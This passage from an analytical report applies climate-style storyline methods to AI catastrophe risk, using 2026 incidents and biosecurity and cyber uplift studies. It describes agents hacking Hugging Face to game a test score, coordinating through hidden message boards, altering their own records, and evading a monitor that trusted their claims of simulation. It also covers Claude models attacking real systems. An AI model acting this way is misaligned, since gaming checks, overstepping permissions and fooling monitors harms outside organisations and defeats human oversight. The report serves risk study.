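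The government needs the ratio of the two probabilities, but not either one by itself. It may be able to judge that criminals are much more likely to get hold of such a tool than a grid AI is to pursue the wrong goal, without putting a number on either. If it can't compare them, it won't be able to tell from the storylines which safeguard to buy, however good they are.

### A safeguard that makes its condition more likely

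Once engineers can restart the grid by hand, utilities may feel safer about handing control to AI. Suppose safeguard A reduces P(H | C) from 0.40 to 0.10, as before, but P(C) rises from 0.05 to 0.20 because more of the grid is now in the hands of AI:

Without A: 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

With A: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The safeguard has achieved nothing, although someone who looked only at the storyline would conclude that it had cut the danger by three-quarters. Buschow and colleagues' formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the conditional ratio of a quarter by the condition's ratio of four gives a joint ratio of one. If P(C) had risen more than fourfold, the safeguard would have made a catastrophe more likely. To check for this, the government would need to know by what factor the safeguard changes P(C), but not the value of P(C) itself.

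Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, sets out the general case. For small changes, the change in an event's probability has three parts:

change in P(H) = P(C) × change in P(H | C)
+ P(H | C) × change in P(C)
+ change in [P(H | not C) × P(not C)]

A storyline covers only the first line. Shepherd argues that climate scientists can usually leave out the second line, because any change in the weather pattern is very uncertain and probably small compared with the effects of heat and moisture. That is reasonable for winds, which flood defences don't affect, but safeguards do affect how utilities and AI companies behave, and may lead them to take more risks.

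### Harm outside the condition

Shepherd leaves out the third line because an extreme event could hardly have happened without the weather pattern that produced it. AI catastrophe could come about in several ways, which is partly why Carlsmith treated the product of his six premises' probabilities as a lower bound.

Suppose P(C) is 5 per cent and there is also a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if C doesn't happen. The total risk is then 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 6.75 per cent. Safeguard A cuts the risk within the storyline by three-quarters, but it lowers the total only to 5.25 per cent, a cut of less than a quarter, because most of the total risk comes from cases where C doesn't happen.

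Misuse adds a further problem because people blocked from one route can look for another. LaTourrette and Willis warn that protecting particular targets may lead terrorists to choose others, which would shift the risk instead of reducing it. In the example, a rise from 5 to about 6.6 per cent in the chance of catastrophe outside the condition would cancel the whole benefit of safeguard A.

Ignoring the chance that the condition fails and catastrophe follows matters most when a conditional claim is reassuring. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then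 just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The figure for flawed arguments may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every flawed paper is retracted. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster provided its monitoring works. If the monitoring fails one time in a thousand, the company would learn more by studying what happens when it fails than by refining the one-in-a-billion estimate.

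## Does a misalignment storyline have well-supported downstream links?

In the summer of 2026, during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, AI agents got into the computers of outside organisations. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. These incidents gave researchers several cases in which to study what happens after an AI company's safeguards fail. Until then, anyone who built a misalignment storyline had to support nearly every link by argument. Chin complained in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) that there were few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe.

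In one misalignment storyline, the condition is that a developer runs many capable agents that put high scores ahead of the developer's intended instructions. The agents then overstep their limits and act together, and for a time nobody notices. Finally, they cause large-scale harm that people cannot reverse.

| Downstream link | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The agents overstep their limits | Seen many times, at several companies |
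| They act together | Seen on a large scale once |
| Nobody notices for a time | Seen, for days and in one case for months |
| They cause harm at scale | Not seen |
| People cannot reverse the harm | Not seen |

The last two links rest on argument alone.

### A tendency without a law

Climate scientists trust the thermodynamic links in a storyline because air can hold about 7 per cent more moisture for each degree of warming, in any storm, past or future. The nearest equivalent in AI is the expectation that a system trained to earn high scores will exploit any gap between the score and what its developers wanted, but there is no comparable figure for the size of the effect.

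In September 2026 Anthropic published an attempt to measure one such link. It built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could complete only by going outside the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so these rates may not carry over to the real world.

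A storm in 2050 will obey the same physics as Storm Boris, but the next AI model may behave quite differently from the last one, and its developer may not know why. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the root cause of its behaviour and did not find a single one. Its researchers also took a partly trained version of the model and added more exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks on which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. They scored how far the model twisted evidence to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10, and this version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Researchers can therefore test causes in AI by experiment, but each result describes a particular model.

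### Overstepping limits

Something close to the storyline's condition occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into a program by using one specified flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. The instructions ruled out other methods, so these agents looked for a way to get a passing score without earning it.

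Some agents thought they might find clues about the scoring at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in breaking into its systems. Many recognised that this was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part, and another that vetoed emailing a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative.

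The storyline's condition almost guarantees this link, since an agent that puts its score above its instructions will break an instruction whenever that raises the score. The incident also shows how far agents will go, in this case from cheating on a test to attacking another company. It is weaker evidence of how often they will do so. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, but most of the agents that OpenAI launched never made contact. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure hacking ability. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

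Anthropic's incidents were smaller. In seven test runs, four Claude models attacked real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

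Anthropic then restarted the models from points partway through each incident, changed the evidence in front of them and watched what they did, somewhat like rerunning a storm in a different climate. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might be doing harm, but barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped of its own accord during the real incident, once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

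Other cases make this the best-supported link in the storyline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Serious cases still seem rare. When Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training, it found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about.

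The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. METR used an AI system to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system classed 97 as seeking information about the scoring or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as seeking to help their peers. The main motive was learning about the scoring for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

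In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had misread the evidence in ways that suited them, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. As with the Pacific moisture at Boulder, investigators had to revise a plausible first explanation when they looked more closely. Storylines that depend on an agent's motives should be expected to need similar revisions.

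### Acting together

OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR followed 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

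Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Others pressured them to do so, especially if they had little computing time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents set off false alarms and apologised for them, and they predicted system resets from patterns that didn't exist. In the week that METR studied, they never found a general way to make their cheating look legitimate, but they didn't need one. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that they had worked out a universal cheat within four hours. They held back from using it because they thought the scorer would also check how they had got their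 answers. Hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get round this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

Most of the evidence for this link comes from one episode and one model. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one agent working alone, so they neither support nor undermine it. OpenAI has said its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, which suggests the July episode was not a one-off. But one researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Nobody has yet shown whether agents without that training would band together in the same way.

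### Going unnoticed

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI investigated and replaced the system, which wiped out the messages agents had left there. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the following evening the agents had a new message board. They began their main attack on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

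By then most of the agents had already stopped. A large share ended their runs at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. The attack may have shrunk by accident before anyone acted to stop it.

Anthropic identified one of its incidents, a run from January 2026, only in August, because its first search had missed a set of records. It also tested whether an existing monitor, which reviews agents' work after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can halt an agent mid-run caught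 this kind of behaviour reliably.

The agents made little effort to hide from people. Some of OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own records, and METR found small examples of this in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. But the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer, and very rarely about deceiving humans. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but METR found none that did.

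So far, people have failed to notice mainly because they were not looking in the right place. Better monitoring could break this link, but that would be much harder if agents tried to hide from people. Even in this case, the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the agents' own view of what they had done. One investigator, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

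### Where the evidence stops

The agents reached private data at Hugging Face, and a Claude model deleted a company's records. Both incidents harmed the organisations concerned, but nothing in 2026 came close to the several million deaths that Chin gives as an example of a catastrophe.

To cause harm on that scale, agents would probably need to be more capable and to control something that many lives depend on. They would also need a reason to cause it, or at least no reason to avoid it. The incidents don't show that agents will meet all of these conditions. One agent at Hugging Face avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines because of the ethical risk, though it carried on with the rest of the attack. Anthropic's models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they were given.

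The main argument for expecting worse is instrumental convergence, and the Hugging Face attack gives it some mild support. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR sorted, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, which would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. But they were interested in these things as a way to pass a test, which a developer can end. That falls far short of being willing to black out a city to keep running.

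There is even less evidence that people could not reverse the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations from them, and existential outcomes. It finds the greatest uncertainty in the steps that lead to permanent harm. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain why nobody would survive and why every attempt to intervene would fail. In July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and OpenAI deactivated the main model. Nobody can make private data private again once others have copied it, but that kind of permanent harm is very different from extinction.

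The climate method therefore suits this storyline poorly. In a storm storyline, scientists take the winds as given, which are the part they understand least. In the misalignment storyline, the condition and the early links have the most evidence and the last two links have none, so taking the condition as given sets aside a question that researchers can partly answer and leaves the ones they can't.

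One way to deal with this is to start the storyline later, as in the power-grid example. If the condition is that misaligned agents already control the grid, people in the relevant industries can check the next links. But the storyline then leaves out how the agents got control, all of which becomes upstream uncertainty.

### Knowing the end but not the path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them is not, so a prediction of catastrophe doesn't need a well-supported path. Everyone knows that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. A weak chess player can predict losing to a strong program without foreseeing its moves. The book includes a detailed story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developer and eventually destroys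 humanity. They present it as an illustration of how events could go, and don't expect them to happen that way.

If they are right, judging the danger by its weakest link is a mistake, because a much more intelligent AI that found one route blocked would take another. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about probabilities when he criticizes the multiple-stage fallacy.

Their examples are better supported than the AI case. People have seen ice melt countless times and have a theory that explains it. Chess programs have a long record of beating weak players, under rules that define what counts as winning. There is no such record for a contest between humanity and a superintelligent AI, and no agreed theory of how one would go.

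A prediction about the endpoint also has conditions of its own. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew these as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident. They considered an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses humans. For this to end in catastrophe, six things must all be true:

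- Such self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds an AI capable of it.
- Attempts to contain the AI fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain. They also didn't need to say which weapon or weakness the AI would use. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't have to specify how catastrophe would happen either, but must still defend each of these conditions or explain why catastrophe could happen without it. Evidence can bear on some of them. In 2026, agents got past OpenAI's limits, and Anthropic's training failed to make Mythos 5 respect boundaries reliably. Both results concern systems much weaker than a superintelligence, so they make those two conditions somewhat more believable but don't establish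 either.

### From capability to harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the storyline in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. After researchers develop a new capability, companies have to build products with it, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. These steps take time, especially where mistakes could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from how much power it has, which depends largely on what people allow it to control.

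They apply this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips converts the whole world into them. They reply that an AI that took its instructions so literally would fail at much simpler jobs, and that nobody would then trust it with more important ones. On this view, people would discover a misaligned system while it could still do little damage.

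The incidents of 2026 give them some support. The failures were partly ordinary, such as a wrongly configured test, and the developers had turned off some of their usual protections. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. People discovered the misbehaviour before it did much damage.

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that nobody had adopted, and it harmed an outside company while OpenAI was still testing it. Slow adoption offers no protection against harm during testing. The agents understood what the test's designers wanted and looked for a way round it, rather than failing because they took their instructions too literally, so good performance on simpler jobs might not have exposed the problem.

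Slow adoption could still protect hospitals and power grids if their managers wait for good evidence before handing control to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most persuasive about harm at scale, the step where evidence for the misalignment storyline runs out. It would weaken if competition led companies to hand over critical systems quickly, or if agents could get into those systems without permission.

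### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The storyline above follows one group of agents at one developer. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that most discussion of existential risk from AI has focused on "decisive" catastrophes of this kind, in which an extremely powerful system causes a sudden, overwhelming event. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken society over years, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

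Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggling with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system intends or controls the outcome.

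A storyline for a decisive catastrophe can follow a single chain from one source. In an accumulative catastrophe, several chains run side by side and make each other worse, so the storyline's condition has to describe the state of a whole society. The Swiss flood of 2011 had a little of this structure, because the fresh snow did no great harm until warm rain fell on it. Scientists could measure the snow and rain and calculate how they combined, but nobody can yet do that for public trust and unemployment. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test models of these interactions and find out what early warning signs would look like.

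The separate parts of the 2040 scenario are easier to support than superintelligence, because cyberattacks, mass surveillance and convincing fakes already exist. The weak links are how these parts would interact and the claim that society could not recover. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more closely connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since most affected economies and supply chains recovered.

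Decisive and accumulative risks also call for different safeguards. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development against decisive risks, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, a network of bodies would monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system. A government that planned for only one of these storylines could be vulnerable to the other.

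### "What failure looks like" and "AI 2027"

Two published narratives illustrate these choices. In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted the essay *What failure looks like*. The essay assumes that people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of making AI systems try to do what their operators want. Christiano did not claim to know how likely that failure was, and he gave no dates for what would follow.

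The essay describes two ways AI could go wrong. In one, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and companies increase reported profits instead of making anything useful. People gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they really want. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because gaining influence is a good way to score well. These systems behave well while that serves them. Then, during a crisis such as a war or a large cyberattack, many of them fail at once and people cannot regain control.

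The economist Robin Hanson disputed the link between more capable AI and worse results for the people it serves. Economists have long studied how employers and clients deal with agents who know more than they do, and Hanson argued that this research gives no reason to expect disaster when the agents become more intelligent. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later reviewed the research and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. Its models rarely include an agent far more capable than the person it works for, and they usually assume that someone can enforce a contract.

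Events since then have supported the beginning of both accounts. OpenAI's agents knew what the designers of their test wanted, but put enormous effort into raising their score instead. That is the same mistake as reducing reported crime rather than actual crime, except that the agents made it knowingly. They also sought access and resources that might be useful later, but METR did not find that they wanted influence for its own sake or were waiting for a moment of human weakness. The gradual loss of control over society is much harder to check. Because Christiano gave no dates, a reader in 2026 cannot tell whether it is late or will not happen.

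*AI 2027* does give dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published this scenario in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In March 2027 the company develops an AI that is better at programming than the best humans, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The copies speed up the company's research, and later that year it finds evidence that a more powerful successor is misaligned. The story has two endings. In one, the company continues, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system, and humanity survives, with a small group of people holding a great deal of power.

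The *AI 2027* storyline has the unstated condition that AI takes over programming very soon and greatly accelerates research. Much of the criticism was about that condition. A physicist who writes as "titotal" argued that one curve in the forecasting model behind the dates would shoot upwards within a few years almost regardless of the starting figures. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised a downstream link instead. He pointed out that the AI's ability to attack grows enormously in the story while people's defences against hacking and disease hardly improve, although the same technology should help with both.

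In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their previous model had. When they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the things they could measure had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. In spring 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again. These revisions don't affect Buterin's objection, which concerns whether people could defend themselves against a powerful AI rather than how soon it arrives.

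The scenario's most important events are still in the future, so its predictions about them can't be checked yet. It did anticipate some features of the summer of 2026, when many copies of an unreleased model worked together inside a leading company and the company's safeguards missed what they were doing. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's AI deliberately deceives its overseers and plans to shape its successors, while the real agents at OpenAI rarely tried to deceive people, and most of them were trying to pass a test.

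## Do misuse storylines rest on firmer evidence?

Criminals already break into hospital networks for money, so a misuse storyline can start from people whose existence and motives nobody disputes. Their past attacks are on record, and researchers can test in advance how much AI would help them. Chin classifies the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional, human-driven and linear, with a direct path to harm. For linear risks, Chin recommends traditional risk management. If that is right, the climate method should suit misuse better than misalignment, because researchers can gather separate evidence for each link in the storyline. Biological weapons and hacking are good test cases, since researchers have studied both in some detail.

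### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

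| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove most of the added risk.

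Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The baseline estimate of 0.3 per cent presumably reflected the belief that such AI was years away, so it was soon out of date. Conditional claims have a practical advantage here. The experts badly misjudged when AI would reach that level, but this did not affect their 1.5 per cent estimate, which already assumed that it had.

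The conditional figure is still an opinion. The experts also gave a slightly higher risk if AI scores well on a test than if it lets half of all non-experts make influenza, although the second condition sounds far more dangerous. Their figures are probably too rough to rank one condition above another.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from what people could do rather than how AI scores on a test. It supposes that AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers produced similar medians, but all their forecasts were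 very uncertain.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI gives beginners laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. One group of 77 could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety filters were switched off.

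Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). Experts had predicted 27 per cent and superforecasters 12 per cent.

AI seemed to help with some parts. In the AI group 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

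The AI group could use o3, which had already matched the virologists. The condition behind the experts' 1.5 per cent estimate was therefore met during the trial, yet AI made little measurable difference to beginners. This result weakens the case that a model with a high test score can make a person dangerous, but does not refute it. Trained biologists might benefit more than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

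The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But the models were more than a year old by late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Researchers can get faster results by testing people at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten novices from subjects such as English and philosophy to answer biology questions, and 47 novices with a technical background to do longer tasks that needed some programming. The laboratory trial gives reason to be cautious about such studies, because a person can do well on screen without being able to do the work by hand.

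### Breaking into a simulated network

A simulated computer network resembles a real one much more closely than a virology test resembles laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy, which imitates that of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had left a weak route for the AI to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

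AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

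The test's conditions matter for a storyline. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. It had automatic security controls, but no staff watching for intruders and responding. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no login details but in effect began with a foothold inside the network.

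The test is therefore strong evidence that an AI with a foothold can take over a well-built network that nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence about getting the foothold, and no evidence about avoiding detection. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than this test showed.

With the safeguards off, the test is less like public use but perhaps more like what a determined criminal could arrange, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking. AISI later found that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

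### A probability for each step of an attack

SaferAI, a research group, has tried to turn evidence like this into estimates of damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, each with the same basic structure:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

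To find P(success), they divide an attack into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, as Carlsmith did with his premises. They first estimate every quantity assuming attackers have no useful AI. Then they estimate how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular hacking problems.

A hypothetical example shows how much the other quantities matter. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the expected damage rises to $20 million. If AI also makes attacks so easy that 1,000 groups attempt them, it rises to $200 million. An analyst who knew the new success rate exactly but assumed there were still 100 groups would underestimate the damage by a factor of ten.

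The nine security experts who worked through one of these models, a ransomware attack on a small company, disagreed far more about the quantities than about the probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

Finding human experts was slow (SaferAI approached 43 to get nine), so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times Claude's.

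Based on the models, the best AI of 2025 appears to have increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They would rather readers used the models to identify their own disagreements, and storylines are also good for this.

### The links without evidence

| Link | Biological weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intends a catastrophe | Not measured | Not measured |
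| AI has the relevant skill | Seen in written tests | Seen in simulated networks |
| AI makes attackers more capable | Small and uncertain effect on novices | Reported in real attacks, but the size is unknown |
| Defenders fail to stop them | Expert opinion only | Not tested against active defenders |
| The harm is catastrophic | Natural pandemics have killed millions | Not seen |

Most of the evidence is about skill and how much AI adds to it, an increase researchers call uplift. No trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, but in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

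If the NCSC is right, the record of past hacking is less useful for a catastrophe storyline than it appears. Six of SaferAI's nine scenarios involve attacks on organisations that have money or valuable data, one involves espionage, and only two involve sabotaging infrastructure. SaferAI chose them partly because such attacks have been common. Past attacks are good evidence of how thieves behave, but someone who wants to kill millions of people may choose different targets and stop at different points.

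The defenders' response is also uncertain. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. His judgement about the balance between the two sides is informed, but a hospital couldn't work out from it how often its own staff would catch an intruder.

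### Attackers adapt

Evidence about a link in a misuse storyline can go out of date because people know about it and adapt. If developers refuse to help attackers, the attackers may use another model, and if one hospital improves its security, they may attack a different one. Scientists who modelled Storm Desmond with 20 per cent more rain didn't have this problem, because rain doesn't adapt to Carlisle's flood defences.

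Something like this already seems to be happening. The NCSC has linked the recent growth in AI-assisted attacks to ready-made hacking tools, which security staff originally used to test their own defences. Attackers combine these tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and so avoid at least some of the developers' controls. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the tools are easy to detect for now because they generate so much suspicious activity, but that the NCSC warns future ones may be stealthier. If they are, a storyline that relies on today's rate of detection could fail for that reason alone.

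AI is changing quickly too. In April 2026 the best model completed AISI's earlier and easier network in only three of ten attempts. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was completing the harder one every time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that established cybersecurity methods were designed for human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable. Those methods cannot represent such rapid changes in ability, or an AI that attacks by itself.

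A defender of storylines can reply that an analyst only has to replace the link that has changed, while someone with only a headline probability has to guess again from the beginning. After AISI's test, someone with a storyline about a health service could raise their estimate of the chance that intruders take over its network. The evidence about how long a hospital can treat patients without its records would be as good as before. Jackson and colleagues describe a mathematical version of this in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events connected by conditional probabilities. Analysts can update the estimates as test results or incident reports arrive.

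The NCSC's statements show how such a revision might work. At the start of November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. An analyst should become more confident that criminals are using AI, but not necessarily that there are more attacks overall, since some criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers had exploited were new, and that basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen, so these are not yet original attacks like those the Astra models carried out in the simulation.

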